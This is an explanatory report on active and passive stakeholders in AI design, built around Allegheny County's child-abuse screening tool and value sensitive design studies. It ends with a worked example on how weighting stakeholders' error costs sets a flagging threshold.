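# Active and Passive Stakeholders in AI Design: How Who Is Involved Changes the System

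## Who counts as a stakeholder, and what makes one active or passive

A stakeholder in an AI system is any person or group that can affect the system or that the system affects. The term covers the engineers who choose the training data, the managers who pay for the work, the employees who read the output, and the members of the public it affects, some of whom never learn that the system exists. These people differ in whether they use the system or only live with its effects, and in whether they can change its design. The first difference often does not predict the second, as a tool that one American county uses to screen reports of child abuse shows.

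### One system and the people around it

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, its staff have used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, when deciding which reports to investigate. The model turns government records into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

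Call screeners and their supervisors use the tool. A screener takes the report, matches the names in it against the county's data and generates a score for each child. The software displays the highest score. If that score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number and sets the decision to "investigate" by default, though a supervisor may override it. There were 23 screener positions in April 2019, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

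The tool scores every child in the household, including any the caller did not describe as a victim, and it also draws on the adults' histories. AP (2022) reported that neither families nor their attorneys are allowed to know the scores, so they can never be sure what part the tool played in their case.

The county's Department of Human Services commissioned the tool. It invited proposals in 2014 with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation, according to its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and gave the contract to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology.

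The people whose records trained the model are also stakeholders. Its builders analysed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and could choose from 800 pieces of administrative information. The county's data came from 21 sources, including child protective services, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. A parent who paid privately for the same treatment would leave no such record. Judges contributed too, since their past removal orders are the outcome the model learned to predict.

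### From Freeman's definition to active and passive

All of these people are stakeholders under the management scholar R. Edward Freeman's 1984 definition, which covers anyone who can affect what an organisation does or is affected by its actions. Many later definitions build on Freeman's, according to *Who's in and why?* (Reed, Graves and colleagues, 2009), a review of stakeholder methods in natural resource management. The word was already in use in the seventeenth century, when it meant the third party who held the stakes of a bet and presumably had no interest in who won.

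Some theorists define stakeholders more narrowly. Bowie, in 1988, counted only those "without whose support the organisation would cease to exist". The families in Allegheny County count under Freeman's definition because the score affects them, but they hardly count under Bowie's because the department can run its hotline without their support, unless they could shut the department down through the courts or elections. Others define stakeholders more broadly than Freeman, including future generations and the natural environment.

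Part of this disagreement is about what the list of stakeholders is for. Reed and colleagues cite Frooman's 1999 argument that the appropriateness of a claim may matter much less than the claimant's ability to affect the firm's direction. That is sound advice for a manager who wants to anticipate trouble, and businesses did use stakeholder analysis mainly to mobilise, neutralise or defeat the people on the list. But it is a poor guide to who deserves a say, because it leaves out the people with the least power. The "whom it affects" half of Freeman's definition matters more in development work and natural resource management, where analysts increasingly wanted to give marginal groups more influence.

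Grimble and Wellard, writing on natural resources in 1997, called those who affect a decision active stakeholders and those affected by it passive stakeholders. They added that one group can be both. For example, villagers might manage part of a forest and also have to live with what a forestry department decides about the rest.

"Affect" is too loose a word for software. Everyone whose records went into the Allegheny model affected it, because different records would have produced a different model, but none of them decided anything. In this report, an active stakeholder is someone who can change a design decision by making it, sharing in it or vetoing it. A passive stakeholder is someone whom the system affects but who has no power over design decisions, whether or not the designers consulted them. A parent who speaks at a consultation is therefore passive, even if the designers take careful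 notes. This definition is strict and has a drawback, since advice sometimes does change a design. But counting everyone consulted as active would make it impossible to ask whether giving people power over decisions produces a different system from only consulting them.

### Direct and indirect, active and passive

The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders comes from value sensitive design, a method researchers have developed since the 1990s to account for human values throughout a technology's design. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders experience its effects but rarely or never interact with it. The method also includes steps for identifying stakeholders.

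Crossing the two distinctions gives four positions, and the Allegheny tool has people in each.

| | Active: can change a design decision | Passive: not asked, or asked without power over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct: interacts with the tool or its output** | Researchers and county analysts who build the model and check its scores | Call screeners and their supervisors |
| **Indirect: experiences the effects, but never or rarely interacts with the tool** | Department leaders who commission the tool, set the rules for its use and answer for the results | Children and parents whom the tool scores; families whose past records trained it; judges whose orders it predicts |

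The screeners and supervisors may look misplaced, because they have considerable freedom. In the tool's first full year, they sent only 63 percent of the reports with a "mandatory" score to investigation. Caseworkers elsewhere seem to use similar discretion. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they considered very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When they departed from a score, they cited the algorithm's heavy reliance on historical data and its lack of context.

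All of that is freedom over how a tool is used. A supervisor who overrides a score changes what happens to one family, but the model will score the next family exactly as before. "In the loop" here means taking part in design, whereas *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) applies the phrase to call workers who weigh this same tool's scores while it runs. These workers had no power to alter the tool, but their judgement can be valuable for catching its errors. During the first year, a glitch caused the tool to display some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers' decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong ones on their screens.

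Authority in one relationship does not carry over into another. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that frontline child welfare workers have power over families but little say over the technologies they use. Scandinavian researchers began developing participatory design around the 1970s to give workers more power over the technologies they used on the job, because using a technology did not in itself give them a say in it.

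The department's leaders, by contrast, do not take calls or generate scores, but they decide what a score does. In 2019, the tool's low-risk protocol, which makes "do not investigate" the default, applied when the highest score was under 11 and every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024, it covered scores up to 12 and households where every child was at least 7. The department writes that leadership drove such changes, with input from frontline staff and its own data analyses. These thresholds affect which families get a visit, and there is no formula for where to set them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research on the Allegheny tool which concluded that its developers' design decisions are in effect policy choices made outside democratic oversight.

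Indirect stakeholders can be active even if they are not officials. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm for assessing which children were at risk of involvement with the juvenile justice system, and they blocked it. Stapleton and colleagues mention the case only briefly, but it clearly shows people outside the design team vetoing a system, and it suggests that people can become active without being invited. They won the power to stop a system, which is narrower than the power to shape one.

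A few parties do not fit the table well. Pennsylvania's legislature limits the model's data, because state law requires unfounded reports to be erased after one year and 120 days, and the tool cannot use them after that. The legislature is a stakeholder under Freeman's definition because it can affect the tool, but it is not an indirect stakeholder in the usual sense because the tool hardly affects it. The foundation that supported the project is harder to place. A funder is active if it can withhold money over a design choice, but not if it just pays and then attends a feedback meeting.

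Individuals can also fall into more than one category. Stapleton and colleagues held workshops on predictive tools with 35 people who had experience of the child welfare system, many of them in more than one role. Some were caseworkers whom an agency had investigated, and some were parents who later worked as parent advocates. The labels describe a person's relation to a particular decision about a particular system, so the same person may have a different label for another decision or system.

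### Degrees of power

A two-way split between active and passive hides a lot of variation, and most writers on participation prefer a scale. The best known is the eight-rung "ladder of citizen participation" from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article on American urban programmes. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing people while calling it participation. Arnstein regarded the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism, because citizens may hear and speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens real power over the decision. Similarly, this report counts consultation as passive involvement.

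Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) adapted this kind of scale to AI in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They compared nine traditions of participation, including participatory design, value sensitive design and participatory democracy, and identified four modes, ordered from least to most power. The last column below gives made-up examples for a family-screening tool.

| Mode | What stakeholders do | What it could mean for a screening tool |
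|---|---|---|
| Consult | Express preferences, for example by ranking policies | Parents rank three thresholds that the county proposes |
| Include | Deliberate about options that others have defined | Parents and screeners debate those three thresholds together |
| Collaborate | Help create candidate designs for selection | Parents and analysts draft alternative sets of variables |
| Own | Shape the procedure and decide the outcome | Parents settle how to decide whether the county should score families at all, and then decide it |

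The lower rows differ from the last partly in who sets the agenda. A parent who ranks three thresholds has no way to say that there should be none. Critics whom Delgado and colleagues cite call it "pseudo-participation" when stakeholders only select or evaluate choices that someone else fixed in advance. According to much of the scholarship behind the framework, people have full power only when they can make decisions about the process as well as the design.

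Each mode can vary with why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved, and how they participate. The Allegheny project gives some idea of how these factors work.

The reason for involving people may be instrumental (their involvement should lead to a better result) or normative (people the system affects ought to be included, whatever the result). A "better" result could be one closer to participants' needs or simply one that is more legitimate for the designers. When outside evaluators told the county to "increase user buy-in", their reason was plainly instrumental.

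The scope for discussion in Allegheny seems to have been limited from the start. The people who wrote the 2014 request for proposals had already chosen predictive analytics, and the county held its three open community meetings to discuss the work to date, the timeline and the results, not whether to have a predictive tool at all.

The county held three early meetings with funders and key outside stakeholders, then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to open meetings. That is a broad list for government software, but participants in workshops that Stapleton and colleagues ran still wanted affected families to have a larger role in decisions about such tools.

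Different forms of participation capture different things. A ranking exercise can reach many people, but it records the preferences they already have. Deliberation theorists object that people learn and change their minds, so they favour bringing small groups together to weigh arguments. Small groups include fewer people, however, so somebody has to choose who takes part.

Delgado and colleagues use these modes to describe projects, not to argue that every project should hand ownership to its stakeholders. They did find, though, that most AI projects that call themselves participatory stay near the consulting end. The modes only partly match the distinction between active and passive stakeholders. People whom designers only consult are passive and people who own the process are active, but for those in between, whether they are active depends on who makes the final choice. Parents who spend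 months drafting sets of variables with the county's analysts are collaborating, but if the department then picks whichever set it likes, the parents have no power over the decision.

### Changes in the design and changes in how people feel

Involving people can change a system, and it can also change their attitudes toward it, such as trust, satisfaction and confidence. A design outcome is a change in the system's purpose, data, objective, thresholds or interface, or in whether anyone builds it. Design outcomes are easy to confuse with changes in attitude because the same meeting can produce both, and because attitudes take much less work to measure.

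The Allegheny County Department of Human Services deliberately left the current allegation, meaning what the caller had just reported, out of the first version of its screening model. It did so because it thought the algorithm was best at assessing longer-term risk and a screener could weigh the allegation alongside the score. When researchers rebuilt the model in 2018, screeners asked for the allegation to be included. The department writes that it "yielded to the requests of the call screening staff" because the addition raised the screeners' confidence in the score.

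So the model's design changed to include new variables, but the department's stated reason for adding them had to do with attitude. It does not say that they made the scores more accurate. Accuracy rose from 70 to 76 percent in the second version, on a measure where 50 percent is chance. But the researchers had also switched to a different statistical method, added birth records and dropped public benefits data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the screeners' request.

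The episode also tests the strict definition of "passive". Under that definition the screeners were passive stakeholders, because the department could have refused their request, even though it accepted. But screeners will ignore a score they distrust, and supervisors were already overriding more than a third of the highest scores. When a tool depends on the cooperation of staff, they probably have some leverage even without a formal say. The families it scores have no comparable leverage, because the tool works the same whether or not they trust it.

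In other cases it is harder to tell what participation changed. The first version also predicted whether a family would be the subject of another report if the county did not investigate. The second version dropped that prediction. Staff had found that cases with high scores on it often did not seem to warrant investigation, and a comparison with hospital data supported their view, so staff feedback was one of at least two causes. The department also writes that feedback from its community meetings influenced the project throughout, but in describing those meetings it names no variable or threshold that changed because of them. In interviews four months after the launch, external stakeholders told the outside evaluators that they appreciated the county's efforts to inform them and felt positive about the tool.

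Stakeholders can also feel that they have little influence even after a design includes what they asked for. In interviews that Kawakami and colleagues published in 2022, some screeners felt that their feedback on the tool counted for little, even though the variables screeners had asked for had been in the model for several years.

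## Direct and indirect stakeholders in value sensitive design

Screeners in Allegheny County could ask for changes to the model partly because the department already saw them as people to consult. Designers often overlook other groups completely, and value sensitive design is largely an attempt to prevent that. Batya Friedman, a computer scientist and designer at the University of Washington, pioneered the method. One of its standard examples is the computerised medical record. Friedman, Kahn and Borning observe in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* that designers of these systems often had in mind the insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses who would use the records, but paid too little attention to the privacy of patients, who would not use them.

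A "value" in this method is anything people consider important in their lives, especially if it concerns ethics. Privacy, safety, trust and fairness are typical examples. Designers are supposed to address such values from the start, while the design is still easy to change.

### Three kinds of investigation

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 techniques, starting with direct and indirect stakeholder analysis. The techniques serve three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study the people concerned through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In a technical investigation, they examine the technology itself, either to see how an existing design helps or hinders a value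 or to build one that supports the value better.

Designers can take these in any order, but they should go back and forth between them. A project on cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, shows why. The team first defined informed consent, using ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. They then checked how two leading browsers had handled cookies from 1995 to 1999, and found that both still accepted every cookie by default. Next they modified a third browser, Mozilla, so that a sidebar listed each cookie as a website set it. While evaluating the new design empirically, they realised that too many requests for consent would lead people to agree without thinking. They therefore added "minimal distraction" to their criteria for informed consent and reworked the software.

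### From a list of people to a design choice

Stakeholder analysis starts with a list of the direct and indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders are usually easy to find because they are the users. For indirect stakeholders, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to write down as many groups as they can and cut the list afterwards. *Methods*, a chapter in a University of Washington teaching guide, describes two common types. A bystander encounters a technology unexpectedly, like a commuter who ends up in a street photographer's picture. A data subject is someone whose data a system collects, like a driver whose number plate a police camera reads. Data subjects are especially important for AI because they include people whose records train a model, like the families in Allegheny County.

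One person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, like an urban planner who uses a traffic simulation at work and lives in the region whose roads she is planning. A design change can also turn a whole group from indirect into direct stakeholders. This happens to patients when a hospital lets them read their own records, though their relatives remain indirect stakeholders.

Designers then have to justify the list, a step that Friedman and colleagues call legitimation. They give a reason, based on analysis or evidence, for including each group, and they should also be able to explain why they left others out. For the Allegheny tool, a team might include parents because a high score can lead the county to investigate them. It might leave out the people who phone in reports, reasoning that the score hardly affects them. Someone could object that callers might hesitate if they knew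 that one call would lead the county to score every child in the household. That objection is much easier to make when the team has written down its reason.

For each group that remains, the team lists likely benefits and harms and matches them to values. Some matches are obvious, such as matching an invasion of privacy to the value of privacy. Others take more thought. A robot's companionship relates to its owner's psychological welfare, but perhaps also to identity and accountability. If members of a group cannot easily speak for themselves, as with young children, the team needs representatives from the group or, failing that, advocates.

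The values on this list will often conflict, within one person as well as between groups. Friedman and colleagues suggest treating a conflict as a limit on the range of acceptable designs, not as a choice between two sides. They imagine interviewing an elderly woman about a video system that lets her family check on her. She does not mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but does not want them to know who the visitors are. If asked only whether she likes the system, she would say no, but her reasons point to a design that might suit everyone, one that reports a visit without showing the visitor.

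Stakeholders' values can affect even the basic structure of a system. UrbanSim simulates how a region's land use and transport might develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Some residents care a great deal about being able to walk around their neighbourhood, and modelling walking required a finer spatial scale than modelling car traffic alone. Most residents would never run the program. The designers drew their list of residents' concerns partly from published research and community projects, so residents could influence the model without speaking to the team. In this report's terms, such residents were passive stakeholders.

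Sometimes the best response is a rule rather than a technical feature. At a large software company, researchers were designing a shared knowledge base in which both asking and answering questions could affect employees' reputations. They worked on technical options, such as anonymous posting, together with management policies, such as whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews.

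### What watchers and watched people thought of a camera

Consulting indirect stakeholders is most useful if they would give different answers from users. Friedman, Kahn and colleagues tested this in *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006) with a camera on the roof of a university building. It filmed a public plaza with a fountain, and a 50-inch screen covering an office window showed the live picture. The display was meant to give the office worker a pleasant view, not to improve security.

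The researchers first surveyed 750 people in the plaza. Only 22 percent said the display violated their privacy (27 percent of women and 17 percent of men). But the survey also listed seven places where the video might appear, from an office in the building to millions of homes around the world, and 55 percent objected to at least one. A follow-up study in Stockholm found a similar pattern, according to the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006).

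They then interviewed 120 people in four groups of 30, each half women. One group was in the plaza and another was in the office with the screen. The other two groups sat in the same office, one with an ordinary window and the other with a covered one, and had to imagine the screen. The table shows the percentage of people in the first two groups who said that each use of the video was "not all right".

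| Use of the video | Men watching | Men watched | Women watching | Women watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, in an office with a window in the same building | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| Live, in a windowless office in the same building | 0 | 13 | 27 | 29 |
| Live, in an apartment half a mile away | 0 | 21 | 53 | 47 |
| Live, in an apartment in Tokyo | 0 | 27 | 53 | 50 |
| Live, in thousands of local homes | 7 | 27 | 47 | 50 |
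| Live, in thousands of homes in Tokyo | 7 | 27 | 40 | 57 |
| Live, in millions of homes worldwide | 0 | 40 | 47 | 50 |
| Shown in the building and also recorded | 53 | 60 | 79 | 93 |

Almost none of the men watching the screen objected to live video, but a noticeable minority of the men in the plaza did. If role made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 1.4 percent of the time. Women objected at similar rates in both roles. The researchers interpret this to mean that women feel more vulnerable in public, for example to stalking, and bring that concern to both roles.

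A designer who interviewed only men who used the screen would have concluded that live video bothered almost nobody. Talking to either people in the plaza or women who used the screen would have corrected this. The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders mattered, but a team that sorted people by role alone could have missed the bigger difference between men and women. Even the men at the screen, the least concerned group, would have alerted the designer to a problem with recording, since about half of them objected to it.

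The men who only imagined the screen expressed more concern than the men who actually watched it, and about as much as the men in the plaza. Having the view, rather than just imagining it, seems to have gone along with lower concern.

Each cell in the table represents only about 15 people, so one person's answer moves a figure by about 7 points. Ninety percent of those interviewed were aged 18 to 25. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their questions drew attention to privacy, so the results may be an upper bound on people's concern. The study measured opinions about a fixed installation and did not test whether designers who heard these opinions would build something different.

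### Parents, teenagers and bus drivers

Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010), in *Parenting from the Pocket*, came closer to design. They studied phone apps that parents use to monitor teenagers, and first wrote roughly 20 short stories, or "value scenarios", about people such apps might affect. In one, a father secretly installs an app to read his son's messages and learns a lot about the son's best friend, including things the friend's parents probably do not know. The friend is an indirect stakeholder, and nobody has told him about the app or asked for his consent.

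The researchers then interviewed nine teenagers and their parents, 18 people in total, and had them switch roles. A parent might answer first as a user of the app and then as someone whose child was friends with a user's child. Opinions differed significantly depending on whether the information concerned a teenager's inner state, such as mood, or external facts, such as location. They also depended on whether there was an emergency and whether the teenager would know about the monitoring. The team turned these findings into a technical requirement that the phone protect a teenager's information in ordinary situations but release it immediately in an emergency.

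That is a design conclusion, though it is based on nine families. Czeskis and colleagues also report that the main differences were between types of information and situation, not between the two roles. The plaza interviews are a reason to be careful with role-switching in general. Men who imagined watching answered like men filmed by the camera, so people who imagine being users may be more sympathetic to indirect stakeholders than real users are.

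Hearing from everyone does not remove a conflict, either. Seventeen pairs of parents and children tested *Circle of Trust*, a later safety app for families. Overall, they significantly preferred it to existing parental control apps. But those who cared most about transparency and control preferred the existing apps, while those who cared about privacy, trust and freedom preferred the new one.

Indirect stakeholders do not always oppose a system. Apps that predict when the next bus will arrive are designed for riders, but they also show whether drivers are on time. In *Attitudes of bus operators towards real-time transit information tools*, Watkins, Borning and colleagues (2013) surveyed 253 drivers from King County Metro, which runs buses in the Seattle area. The drivers' union helped recruit them. On two questions, 93 and 91 percent of drivers were positive or neutral about real-time information.

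The drivers were more divided about possible new tools, though most supported each one. Watkins and colleagues report that 89 percent supported more tools for blind and deaf-blind riders, and 88 percent supported an app for reporting problems such as graffiti or broken parts at stops and on buses. Support fell to 66 percent for showing data on past performance and 61 percent for showing how full a bus was. A survey of riders alone would not have revealed this ranking, which is useful to a team deciding what to build next.

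### Value dams and flows

Value sensitive design's most explicit procedure for choosing between options that stakeholders disagree about has two steps. First, the team removes any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose (a "value dam"). Then it favours the remaining options that many stakeholders like (a "value flow"). For example, researchers showed patients with implanted heart devices rough mock-ups of ways to keep the devices secure, including a bracelet printed with a password and a tattoo that encoded one, and then eliminated the approaches that patients found objectionable.

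Unlike a simple vote, the procedure protects minorities. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have set the minimum size of a minority that can block an option at around 7 to 10 percent, but they call the right threshold "an open research question". The result also depends on who is in the sample, as an illustrative example shows.

Suppose that 3 in 4 indirect stakeholders strongly oppose an option and no direct stakeholders do. The team removes any option that at least 10 percent of participants strongly oppose. If it recruits 36 direct and 4 indirect stakeholders, 3 of the 40 participants (7.5 percent) strongly oppose the option, so the team keeps it. If it recruits 20 of each, 15 of the 40 (37.5 percent) strongly oppose it, so the team removes it. The decision changes because the mix of participants changes, even though opinion within each group stays the same.

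More generally, the percentage who object is the indirect stakeholders' share of the sample multiplied by the proportion of them who object:

share of sample × 0.75 ≥ 0.10, so share of sample ≥ 0.133

Indirect stakeholders therefore need to make up at least 13.3 percent of the participants for their opposition to affect the decision. Changing the cut-off within the range that researchers use can also reverse the decision. At 7 percent instead of 10, the team would have removed the option even with only 4 indirect stakeholders taking part.

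One solution is to apply the cut-off to each group separately. Opposition among indirect stakeholders is then 75 percent in both samples, so the team removes the option either way. But in a group of four, each person is 25 percent, so any one of them can block an option. To avoid both problems, a team has to recruit enough indirect stakeholders, who are harder to recruit than users because they have less reason to take part.

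The plaza interviews show how the choice of whom to ask can change which displays a team keeps. Suppose we treat "not all right" as strong opposition, which probably overstates it, and apply a 10 percent cut-off to the seven live displays. If the team asked only the men at the screen, it would remove none of them. If it asked only the men in the plaza, or both the men and the women at the screen, it would remove all seven. These figures come from very small groups, and the researchers did not use their data in this way.

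The bus survey illustrates a different difficulty, which is that people who do not support a feature may not strongly oppose it. Some 39 percent of drivers did not support showing how full a bus was. If just over a quarter of those drivers strongly opposed it, a 10 percent cut-off would rule the feature out despite majority support. If nearly all of them were indifferent, it would not. A team that plans to use value dams therefore has to ask how strongly people object, not just whether they are in favour.

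A value dam gives participants a veto, and so makes them active stakeholders, only if the team commits to the result in advance. Otherwise the team still chooses the options, the participants and the cut-off, and can ignore a result it does not like.

### How closely researchers have followed the method

Few published projects seem to carry out all of these steps, or at least few describe doing so. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, searched the academic literature from 1996 to 2016 and found 219 papers they could read. Of these, 106 came from related fields and used none of the three investigations. Most of the others discussed particular values or techniques. Only 17 described using all three investigations to develop a technology.

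Of those 17 projects, only 3 gave a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders. One team held a brainstorming session, another reviewed the literature and conducted interviews, and a third sorted people by how they would interact with the system. The third approach seems likely to favour users over everyone else. Only 4 projects, including the cookie project, reported going back and forth between investigations, although this is supposed to be central to the method. The parent-teenager and bus driver studies are among the 17 but in neither of these groups.

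Winkler and Spiekermann also found gaps at later stages. Nine projects explicitly identified possible harms and benefits. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but only one, the company knowledge base, used a structured and reproducible method, value dams and flows, to resolve the conflicts.

The step from values to features is especially important because it determines whether a stakeholder's concern becomes part of the design. All 17 projects proposed technical measures. In 11, the researchers looked for suitable features in existing technology and relied mostly on their own background knowledge, though some also used customer reviews, rankings or interviews. The other six used approaches such as collaboration with stakeholders, brainstorming, or value dams and flows. So in many projects, stakeholders may have influenced which values the designers considered but not how they addressed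 those values.

The review counts what researchers reported, and some teams probably did more than they wrote down. It also ends in 2016, before large language models existed. More fundamentally, it does not compare these systems with similar ones designed without the method. It shows that researchers often applied the method loosely, but not whether applying it strictly would have led to better or even different systems.

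### Objections, and how the method's authors respond

The category of indirect stakeholders is so broad that it could include almost anyone. Friedman and her colleagues acknowledge in their chapter on information systems that, for some designs, one could probably count every human as an indirect stakeholder. Their article on the plaza adds future generations, and *Methods* also allows for salmon, rivers and sacred mountain tops.

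They respond with the rule of thumb that designers should give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. The 2017 survey adds that strong effects matter particularly when a moral issue is involved. This is sensible, and any team with a budget needs something like it. But it requires designers to judge how strongly a system affects people before talking to them, and small groups with moderate concerns will tend to drop out. Friedman, Hendry and Borning list the decision to set some indirect stakeholders aside, and how to justify it, among the areas where the method most needs new ideas.

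A related worry is that the designer draws up the list of stakeholders. Winkler and Spiekermann cite a 2011 argument by Manders-Huits that accidentally leaving out stakeholders can infringe important values. Designers are likely to think first of people like themselves or people they already know, who often aren't the ones with the most to lose.

Legitimation helps because it requires designers to give reasons that others can criticise. Friedman and colleagues also tell designers to check their initial list against evidence from the field and to disclose their backgrounds and values. For example, a team working on recorded interviews from the Rwanda tribunal published a description of its members, who included North American researchers and Rwandan counsellors, and stated that it was independent of the Rwandan government and the United Nations. The UrbanSim designers noticed that they leaned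 towards environmental protection, although the project had promised to treat economic development even-handedly, so they scheduled regular design reviews to keep their preferences in check.

These measures make bias easier to see, and the design reviews may have reduced it. But none of them gives anyone outside the team a right to add a group to the list. Fieldwork is probably the best safeguard, because the people designers interview can mention others the designers forgot. But only 3 of 17 projects described a reproducible way of finding stakeholders, so outsiders would often have had little to criticise.

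The most important objection for this report is that identifying people gives them no power. A team could list every family in Allegheny County, record each likely harm and still build exactly what it had planned. Friedman and her co-authors agree that power is a separate matter. They note in their chapter that power within an organisation often doesn't follow the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders. Assembly-line workers, for example, may be in either category and have no control over the system. The chapter refers readers to participatory design for ways of making power more equal. The 2017 survey recommends giving less powerful people real opportunities to contribute ideas and concerns with as little risk to themselves as possible. It also suggests that a project can use its officially stated values to justify including them.

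Some projects have gone further than interviews. In one, researchers asked homeless young people, police officers and service providers to build mock-ups of a phone that would help keep homeless young people safe. The participants then looked at stories that people from these groups had written for an earlier study. One young man had written that he would use his phone to record police who harassed him. Another thought phones did not keep people safe, because someone who called the police about a crime might "get beat up later for snitching". Each participant picked a story and either changed the mock-up in response or explained why it did not need to change.

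This is closer to collaboration than to consultation, but the method allows a team to hand over the final choice without requiring it. Designers can therefore follow every step and still leave the families, patients or drivers on their list as passive stakeholders.

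## Theory: why involvement should change a design, and when it cannot

Involvement can change a system only if what participants contribute affects a design decision. This could happen in four ways. Participants may know things the designers don't, want different things, have power over the decision itself, or have power over which options anyone considers. Each of these can fail, and a small invented example helps show where.

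### How costs turn into a threshold

Suppose a tool estimates the probability p that a child is in danger, and an agency must choose how high p has to be before the tool flags the case for investigation. A wrongful flag sends an investigator to a family where nothing is wrong, and a missed case leaves a child in danger. According to *Sibyl* (2021), a study of machine learning in child welfare screening, wrongful flags can cause lasting distress and damage parents' finances and careers, while missed cases prolong a child's suffering and, at worst, end in death.

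Call the cost of a wrongful flag c_FP (for "false positive") and the cost of a missed case c_FN (for "false negative"). Flagging a case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Not flagging it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP, or equivalently p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the rule in this form, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general one. The simple form assigns no cost to correct decisions, although even a justified investigation is hard on a family. It also needs p to be a true probability, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. A score that only ranks families by risk is not enough.

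Suppose caseworkers put the cost of a wrongful flag at 1 and the cost of a missed case at 4, which gives a threshold of 1/5, or 0.2. Families put them at 3 and 2, which gives 0.6. If the agency gives families' costs a weight of w and caseworkers' costs a weight of 1 − w, a wrongful flag costs 1 + 2w and a missed case costs 4 − 2w. These add up to 5, so the threshold is (1 + 2w)/5.

The table applies this to ten cases with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. On average, five of the ten children are in danger.

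| Weight on families' costs (w) | Threshold | Cases flagged | Expected wrongful flags | Expected missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Philadelphia's probation department made this choice when it worked with researchers on a tool to predict which probationers would commit serious crimes. Its officials decided that missing a dangerous person was 2.6 times as bad as wrongly treating someone as high-risk, according to a National Institute of Justice article. In a simple two-way tool like the one above, that ratio would mean a threshold of about 0.28. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the researchers, said that balancing the errors was "not the job of the team's statisticians". His reason was that the agency's leaders have to live with the consequences, though probationers do too.

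### New information

Information from participants can change p without changing anyone's costs. Suppose a record of missed medical appointments raises one family's score to 0.25, and parents point out that the clinic cancelled many of them. If the corrected score is 0.15, the caseworkers' tool flags seven cases instead of eight. Lowering a score of 0.95 by the same amount would not change whether the family is flagged, because 0.85 is still far above the threshold.

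For involvement to change a design, participants have to know something relevant that the designers don't, the designers have to believe them, and the system has to be able to record the information. A database with no field for who cancelled an appointment can't use what the parents said about it, even if someone wrote it down. *ONION* (Makovska, Fletcher and Stoyanovich, 2025) tries to deal with this by involving people while a team is still deciding what a database should record. Participants start with free-form stories and sketches, experts turn these into a formal data model, and participants then check whether it still matches what they meant. The paper reports that workshops in Ukraine produced richer data models this way, though it describes the results as early.

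Participants' information can matter even if they have no power, because a designer who wants accurate scores has good reason to use it. Consultation can therefore be enough. But this also limits the argument for involvement, because an audit of the clinic's records might have found the same error without involving the families.

### Different preferences

Asking families about costs can change the tool only if their answers differ from the caseworkers'. There is some evidence that they do. In interviews with 12 parents and social workers, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) found that participants did not agree on what was fair. Twelve people are too few to show how far the two groups differ.

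Disagreement also has to be large enough, and carry enough weight, to move a case across the threshold. In the example, a weight of 0.1 moves the threshold but changes no decision, partly because there are only ten cases. With 1,000 cases whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same weight would remove about 40 flags. In the ten-case example, the first flag disappears at a weight of 0.125 and the next at 0.375. The four cases scored 0.65 or higher stay flagged at every weight because the families and caseworkers agree on them.

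People may also misreport their preferences. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) lists strategy, social image and fear of punishment as reasons. Fear seems especially likely when the agency asking the questions can also investigate the people answering them. In the example above, families who know that their costs will get half the weight can strategically claim costs of 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 2. The averages are then 3 and 2, and the threshold is 0.6, which is what the families wanted. If caseworkers respond by claiming 0 and 5, the threshold becomes 0.5 and no longer reflects anyone's real preferences.

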